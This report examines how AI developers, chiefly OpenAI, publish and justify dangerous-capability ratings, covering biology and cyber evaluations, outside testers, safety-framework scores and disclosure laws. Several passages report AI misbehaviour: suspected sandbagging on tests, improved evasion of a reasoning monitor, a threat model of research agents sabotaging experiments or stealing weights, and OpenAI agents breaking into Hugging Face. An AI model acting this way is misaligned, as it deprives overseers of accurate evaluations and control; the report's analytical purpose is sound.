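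The biggest gap in what OpenAI publishes is how it turns test results into a rating. After the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passes three of the four High tests, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for keeping the High rating. But it also treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High with only two passes each. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many failures would lead it to lower a rating, so a reader can check how it calculated the 85 per cent but cannot work out what it would have done if the score had been 75. OpenAI sensibly warns that the tests measure particular abilities and do not fully examine whether a model could cause biological harm, which makes the scores even less decisive.

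### How reviewers grade the developers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which contain the promises behind the ratings, against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

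A company that adopted the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore do much better by adopting practices already in use, although comparing a young industry with nuclear power will naturally produce low scores.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity likewise uses "many" and "hardened" without defining them. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a promise.

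The scores are based on written commitments, so they don't reflect unwritten good practices or show whether a company keeps its promises. The scoring also involves judgement, but Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can identify exactly which judgements they disagree with.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall score in the table is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

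| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | A gap that the index identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Thresholds are qualitative |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Unclear which internal body can stop a release |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Framework needs an auditing mechanism |
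| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D | No published framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D | No test data on AI research ability |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No full published framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No full published framework |

The "Information sharing" column mainly covers things that don't help a reader check a capability rating. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

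The risk assessment grade is more useful because it covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift studies and outside review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received C+, but the institute puts OpenAI first because it runs a wider range of tests and uses outside testers.

The gap between these three companies and the rest is more informative than the differences among the three. Reviewers gave the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, an F for risk assessment. They also found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. A company without a full framework has no complete set of thresholds for rating its models, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to. The absence of a worrying rating from such a company is therefore not evidence that its models are safe.

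The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI released Astra and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Disclosures about these models still leave the decisive thresholds unclear, as OpenAI's biology tests and thezvi's complaint about Mythos 5.2 show.

### Outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in biology

External evaluators can supply some of the missing evidence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a timetable of its work with OpenAI. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so it had 18 days to consider the preliminary findings but only four to consider the final report. Readers seldom get this information, though STREAM includes it.

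OpenAI, SecureBio and a third tester, Sequitur Research, reached different conclusions about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved in biology. In OpenAI's results, as thezvi reads them, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones. SecureBio found improvements on some tests and declines on others, with no distinct jump in ability. Sequitur reported large improvements. Two leading experts judged the model weak at coming up with threats.

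The testers probably disagreed because they measured different skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Sequitur's test, in which the model carries out laboratory work in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. OpenAI's High tests consist mostly of questions about laboratory problems. A model could easily improve at carrying out a long procedure without improving at answering questions about one.

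thezvi suspects a more worrying cause, that the model recognised the tests and deliberately or otherwise held back, which researchers call "sandbagging". OpenAI did report more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when someone was testing it. Sequitur's harmless organisms may also have looked less like a weapons test. But the scores would look much the same if the model had simply improved at one skill and not at another.

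The slight decline on the High tests could also come from how OpenAI scored refusals. If it again counted them as correct, a model that refused less often could get a lower adjusted score without being any less capable. This seems to have happened with GPT-Rosalind-6, whose adjusted score was lower than Astra's even though the two models have the same weights. Readers would need the refusal rate for every test to check this explanation.

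It is also unclear how much Sequitur's result counted towards the rating. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess the High and Critical levels from "additional informational assessments". Based on the section numbers thezvi gives, both Sequitur's and SecureBio's work are among the informational ones. This suggests that OpenAI treated them as background, though the results may still have had some influence. OpenAI's own Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes, is exploratory too. In this test, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which is too few to settle a rating.

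SecureBio's most important finding concerned safeguards. It tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards and one without the separate software that monitors conversations. An early copy of the version without monitoring software rarely refused to help users evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests more often under similar conditions. SecureBio found this weakness in one layer of protection while OpenAI could still fix it before release. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would not have encountered the fault directly.

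### Outside tests in cybersecurity

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results of the company's short exercises by skill. Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94 per cent. It also scored 100 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with Sol's 85. The two models were practically equal at avoiding detection, with 52 and 51 per cent. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it had not succeeded against fully hardened ones.

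The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran a larger exercise, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An unrelated fault cut short one further run, according to Mathur.

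Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives more detail from AISI's technical report. Each model began on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for the network. It had to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research department by obtaining the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours and 18 minutes reported in Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) must therefore come from an unusually fast run.

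The configuration error that AISI reported was in the network's router. It let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore show what the models can do once they have internal access, but not whether they can gain that access themselves. The error probably does not explain the difference between the models, since Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting both inside and outside the network.

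AISI also listed several ways the network was easier to attack than a real one might be. It had automated protection on its computers but nobody watching for intruders. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The absence of a security team is especially important because evasion was the skill in which Irregular found Astra had barely improved on Sol.

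The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's statement that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about what the models can do, since more computing time or a skilled human partner might improve the results, but it does not establish a minimum success rate against real companies. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

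AISI's account of how the models succeeded is the part of its work most useful for judging Astra's rating. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Anews reports that the researchers thought the findings supported a Critical rating for both models. The findings are especially helpful on new kinds of attack, where OpenAI's own evidence was weaker, but they appeared three months after OpenAI's determination. In September, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own trials and Irregular's more cautious results.

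GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time in AISI's tests, so the success rates can't show whether the newer model is more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper. According to thezvi, Irregular's results show no improvement between the two.

### Should developers publish more?

Developers' best reason for withholding detail is that publishing it could help an attacker. A full threat model for a biological weapon would show which steps are hardest and how an AI model might help with them. McCaslin and colleagues accept this argument and recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

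Some details are confidential for other reasons. The academics who supplied results for Bio-Probe had not published them, and releasing the answers would also spoil the test for any later model trained on them. Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold some elicitation methods, because a competitor could use them to improve its own models' performance. It is a much less convincing reason to withhold the number of runs or the qualifications of the experts who set a baseline.

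Critics reply that developers could publish most of the missing information safely. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Without helping anyone make a weapon, OpenAI could say how many hardened systems count as "many", or how many biology tests a model would have to fail before it lost its High rating.

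External evaluators have already described dangerous results without explaining how to reproduce them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of the model without safeguards identified a way to evade certain DNA screening systems, though a malicious person would find it inconvenient in practice. The summary does not describe the method. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it published its limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and reported that performance was still improving at that limit. Readers can see from this that the limit may partly explain the model's failures, and these details give an attacker very little help.

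The critics seem right that developers should publish their thresholds and reasoning, because outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished threshold has changed. The strongest objection is that a precise published threshold may turn out to be wrong, and the developer will then face pressure either to follow a bad rule or to change it in public. But a developer can publish a provisional number and explain later why it changed it.

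Statements from independent bodies are a good substitute for publishing details that really are dangerous, although much depends on who makes them. SecureBio relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and it employs two of the eight people who wrote STREAM. This is no reason to dismiss its findings, which included an unwelcome one about GPT-6.2 Astra. But a developer can choose which private evaluators to invite back, so a government institute is better placed to say publicly that the evidence does not support a rating.

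## When must ratings be published, and when do they appear?

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for developers of the most advanced AI models, but only California's is in force in December 2026. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. In the European Union, developers that follow the official code of practice give a much fuller report to a regulator, but the public may get only a summary. None of these rules sets a deadline that starts when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, so a company can know about one for months before it has to tell the public.

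### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties relevant to ratings apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

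A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to follow its own safety framework. A system card containing this information is enough. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

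The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The number of customers makes no difference, so OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber to only a few vetted customers would have counted as deployment. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer can send an unreleased model to SecureBio or Irregular for evaluation without publishing anything.

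Developers have more freedom over updates. Each large developer decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but its framework must explain how it makes that decision.

It is less clear that the law requires a capability rating. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's framework sets a far higher threshold for harm, starting at thousands of victims.

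California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list AI self-improvement. A model that greatly accelerated AI research would pose such a risk only if the acceleration contributed to one of the listed events, such as a loss of control. OpenAI still rates its models for self-improvement because its own framework includes the category.

The law also requires only "summaries" and does not mention test scores, pass marks or the number of runs. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable, without saying how capable the model is. OpenAI's card for Astra contains much more than this.

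### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk, and sets the same deadline as California for reports on new models.

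The differences are mostly in supervision. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act, and Alston & Bird notes that this will extend the department's authority to large AI developers outside finance. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York may therefore be able to require more detail without passing another law if companies publish summaries that say very little.

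A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to deter OpenAI or Google, but a public lawsuit might worry them more. The rule also makes a company's written promises legally binding.

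Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

The start date for reports on new models is less clear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate date for them, which suggests January 2027. But the reports must summarise assessments made under developers' frameworks, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. The uncertainty matters little in practice, because the same companies already have to publish in California. Davis Wright Tremaine regard the three state laws as a de facto national standard.

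Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, a difference that Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out. A database could then take a result directly from the developer's file instead of relying on a news story. The Act does not prescribe a common format, though, so each company could use its own labels and structure.

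From 2028, large developers in Illinois will also need a yearly audit by an outside organisation with no financial interest in them. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether reports came out on time, but the auditor does not have to repeat any tests or decide whether a rating was right.

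### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one that covers dangerous capabilities.

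The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the European market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay.

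The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. A company must publish a summary of its report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary at all for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison model. The measure on public summaries sets no deadline, so a company could send the AI Office everything on release day and publish its summary several weeks later.

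European readers benefit from California's law because a company that releases the same model in California and Europe must publish its Californian report by release day, and anyone in Europe can read it.

Unlike the state laws, the code requires each company's framework to estimate when the company expects to have a model above the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The AI Office can see these estimates without redactions, so it should have some warning before a company's models reach a higher level, although the code does not require the forecasts to prove correct.

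| Law or code | Report on a new model | Permitted redactions | Deadline for serious incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public, by release | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or as other laws require | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Public, by release | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
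| Illinois SB 315 | Public, by release, with machine-readable summaries | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Begins on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Full report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later; public summary only where necessary, with no deadline | To the AI Office: only as national security law requires. To the public: details that would weaken safeguards, and commercial secrets | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use since August 2025; Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |

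All three states require a developer to describe what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it can do so safely, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules cover only information that the developer has put into the document, so a company that never writes down how many failed tests would lower a rating doesn't have to explain the omission.

### How long after release do cards appear?

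Before 2026, the timing of system cards depended on companies' promises. In 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new public models. At a summit in Seoul the next year, a larger group that included xAI promised to be open about how it handled severe risks, but neither promise included a deadline.

| Model | Release | System card | Lag in days |
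|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
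| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | September 2026 | Under 30 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

The 2026 cards in this table are more punctual than the 2025 ones, but this doesn't show that California's law ended late publication. OpenAI published cards for o3 and GPT-5 on release day in 2025, when no law required it to. Four of the 2025 releases are well known because critics complained about them, so they make that year look worse than it was. The 2026 releases come from the two companies with the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. Judging the law's effect requires checking whether companies that used to publish late, or not at all, have changed.

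There is some evidence that the laws have affected safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. But these companies were also releasing much more capable models and might have revised their frameworks anyway.

Outsiders can find the lag hard to measure. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the web page where the company collects its cards, lists most of them by title without a date. It also lists updates and addenda separately. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, has an addendum to Astra's card instead of its own. Where OpenAI does give a date, it can be wrong, as on the o3 card. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best evidence of the date comes from a reader, thezvi, who noticed that OpenAI changed a passage about self-improvement on launch day, so a version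 of the card must have been public by then.

### Disputes over late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in April and a more detailed one later that month. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had also checked the model.

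Google's critics had the better argument about the purpose of the Seoul promises, because people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and any danger it posed did not depend on whether Google called it experimental. Google had a fair technical defence, since the promises set no deadline for publishing. California's definition of "deploy" would now settle the dispute in the critics' favour, because it contains no exception for experimental public releases.

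OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, was a milder case. For the first 23 days, only subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan could use it, and the company published the card when it extended access to other paying customers. Those first subscribers were third parties, so California's law would have required the card on the first day if deep research counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model, although a gradual release limits how many people can misuse a model.

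An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. This was plausible, since two days later OpenAI released o3, a more capable model, with a full card, but readers had to take the company's word for it. SB 53 improves on this by replacing the company's opinion with a measure of computing power. However, most outsiders still can't check a company's claim that a model is below the limit, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

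xAI had the longest delay. When it released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This answered the charge that xAI had done no testing, but people who used Grok 4 in those six weeks still had no results to judge it by.

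### From finding to public record

Information about a model can be late at several points, not only at its release. A developer may know of a dangerous ability long before disclosing it, journalists need time to report on the model's card, and adding the news to a database takes more time.

OpenAI published its first finding about Astra, a "cannot rule out" statement, in August 2026, the day after it reached that conclusion. It did so voluntarily, because Astra had not yet been released and California's deadline for a public report had not arrived. If OpenAI had waited for that deadline, the public would have learned of the finding on 3 September, 28 days after OpenAI reached it.

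For GPT-6.2 Astra, part of the delay was useful because it gave OpenAI time to fix a weakness that SecureBio had found in the model's refusals. If OpenAI had been forced to publish at once, it might have revealed the weakness to attackers before fixing it.

The press can report quickly. Help Net Security covered OpenAI's August statement about Astra three days later. The story would have been out of date a month after that statement.

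The last step, from news to database, has no deadline, and government records will do little to speed it up. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin yearly reports on serious AI incidents in 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028, and Illinois' by January 2029. All three states will publish only anonymous, combined information, so database editors often won't be able to tell which model was involved. Private databases will still have to rely on journalists and on what developers choose to announce.

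Reporting can also become circular. The European Commission's code requires companies to look for incidents involving their models in sources such as media reports, social media and incident databases. This is sensible, since a company can't observe everything its customers do. But if a database entry comes from a news story about the company's own announcement, the company could mistake the entry for independent evidence.

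A capability rating would not normally appear in an official incident report, because discovering that a model could do harm does not count as an incident. California's definition of an incident, for example, covers serious harm, certain thefts or losses of control that injure or kill someone, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer must report such an event within 15 days of learning of it, but has no comparable deadline for reporting that its unreleased model can break into hardened systems on its own.

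The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the definitions matter. It looks like a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the EU's code, which gives a company five days to report such a breach after learning that its model was involved. The same event would be harder to classify in California. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so the classification would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how far this had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

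### Models that only the developer uses

Delays may be longest for models that a developer uses internally. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI calls the model its first "externally released" one to reach High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

OpenAI may have written "externally" only to distinguish the public release from internal use, since the card has a section on internal deployment and OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.2 Astra before its customers could. But in September the company called GPT-6 Astra the first model it was designating as Critical in cybersecurity, with no such qualification. The narrower claim about self-improvement leaves open the possibility that an earlier internal model reached High, which OpenAI could confirm or rule out in one sentence.

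Even on a charitable reading, OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before the public knew its rating, though it is unclear for how long. SecureBio had access to the model by 26 October, 22 days before its release, so a version capable enough to be worth testing existed by then.

This matters more for self-improvement than for the other categories, because a model good at AI research can do damage while only its developer has it, whereas one good at designing pathogens mainly endangers the public once outsiders can use or steal it. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes how a model good at AI research might alter test results, create unsuitable training data, put security flaws into research software or mislead researchers about their experiments. The work could look ordinary, pass human review and weaken the safety measures for later models. OpenAI also raises the possibility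 that research agents might obtain login details or copies of a model's weights. By the time a rating appears on release day, the model may have been doing this kind of work for weeks.

According to thezvi, OpenAI's controls on internal use are similar to those on external use. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, but he doubts that these measures would be enough in the cases that matter most. One reason for concern is OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. OpenAI can see these results and adjust its controls before release, but the public can't judge whether it has done so until the card comes out.

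State laws deal with internal use mainly through confidential reports. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. New York and Illinois have similar rules but give the state a say in changes to the schedule. All three states exempt these summaries from public records laws, so journalists cannot obtain them by request.

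Three months is also long enough for a developer to release a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A company could start using a model internally just after sending one summary and release it before the next was due. The regulator would then learn nothing from the confidential summary that it could not read in the system card. And because California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out self-improvement, a developer might argue that a High rating in that category did not belong in the summary. The developer's framework must cover the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, which weakens this argument but does not rule it out.

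The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model, and that it commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold. Both would help, because together they would give a regulator the information when internal risks begin.

There are reasonable objections to making developers disclose earlier. An early finding may rest on a faulty test or change with better evidence. Announcing an unreleased model's abilities could also reveal to competitors what a company is working on and to thieves what is worth stealing. If the deadline were counted from a company's determination, the company could avoid it by postponing the determination and calling its evidence preliminary.

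Most of these objections are to telling the public, and a confidential notice would meet them. New York and Illinois already expect developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, often before anyone fully understands what happened, and let them amend the report later. The same arrangement could work for dangerous abilities. To stop companies from delaying the notice by postponing a rating, the deadline could start when a developer starts using a model widely among its staff, whether or not it has settled on a rating. The public could wait somewhat longer, but not indefinitely, since a developer may keep its most capable model in-house for as long as it likes. OpenAI's August statement about Astra shows that a company can warn the public about an unreleased model without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

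## What happens when a rating or its scale changes?

A rating that was correct on release day can mislead readers later if the developer edits the system card, releases another version of the model under almost the same name, or redefines the scale. The edits OpenAI describes in its 2026 cards mostly concern safeguards, explanations and test scores, and they do not change existing ratings. New versions and new scales cause more confusion, because reports about the old ones stay online.

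### Edits to a published card

OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The next day, it added information about the safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in its API, the service that lets other companies build the models into their own software. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, archived OpenAI's note describing the update. The added information was no reason to change the rating.

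The card for GPT-6 Astra has a more detailed change log, in which OpenAI lists six changes from September 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained more fully how its alignment tests work, and warned that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable |
| 9 September | Rewrote a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it; removed a chart and added examples |
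| 22 September | Corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a faulty setup |
| 22 September | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 22 September | Noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's new results in the appendix |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra |

None of these changes affects Astra's rating. But the card now also contains OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI describes the appendix on these models only as "information" in the log, so a reader who searched the log for ratings would miss these two new ones.

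Scores can also change from one card to the next even if the older card isn't edited. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. It also advises against comparing its safety scores with those in previous cards, because its tests, grading methods and policies change. Anyone who graphs scores from several cards could therefore mistake the effect of a new test for a difference between models.

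The launch-day edit to the GPT-6.2 card is harder to reconstruct. OpenAI published the card, which also has a change log, on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that OpenAI softened the section on AI self-improvement that day, from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". Both phrases appear to be his paraphrases. He doesn't quote either version of OpenAI's sentence or explain what "this" was, and he considers the two versions close enough to each other.

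The difference may matter more than he suggests. If OpenAI was writing about a further jump in AI research ability, the earlier wording was a forecast that outsiders could later check, but the newer wording fits almost any outcome. The edit left the rating in place, since thezvi also quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold. A log like Astra's would not show the original sentence, because OpenAI describes its changes there without quoting the text it replaced. Readers would need a saved copy of the earlier version.

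### When new evidence appears after release

Events can cast doubt on a rating even if the developer never edits the card. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some experts argued that the company's models had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. The article also mentions a possible defence of the lower rating, which is that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

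At the time, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High. In August, it released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and again treated them as High in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. In September, OpenAI made its first Critical determination, for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in.

Wildeford's request was reasonable whichever rating was right. One successful break-in doesn't show that a model can attack many hardened systems. But because those terms were undefined, outsiders couldn't tell what further evidence would have changed the rating.

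### New versions with their own ratings

OpenAI rates versions of a model separately, but different versions can share a name. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. None reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI kept the names Sol and Luna for the August versions, while the July versions remained in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI tells the versions apart by month. Both months' versions received the same ratings, so a reader who confused them would still have the right ratings but might have the wrong test scores.

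Information about a model can also be spread across several documents. Someone looking up GPT-6 Luna has at least three to check: the appendix in Astra's card, the October update that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for a Luna update dated 29 October.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on the same day, and their ratings differ only in AI self-improvement. thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests in that category:

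| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained language model at one task, with limited time and computing power |
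| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition, which OpenAI then ranks against reference solutions |

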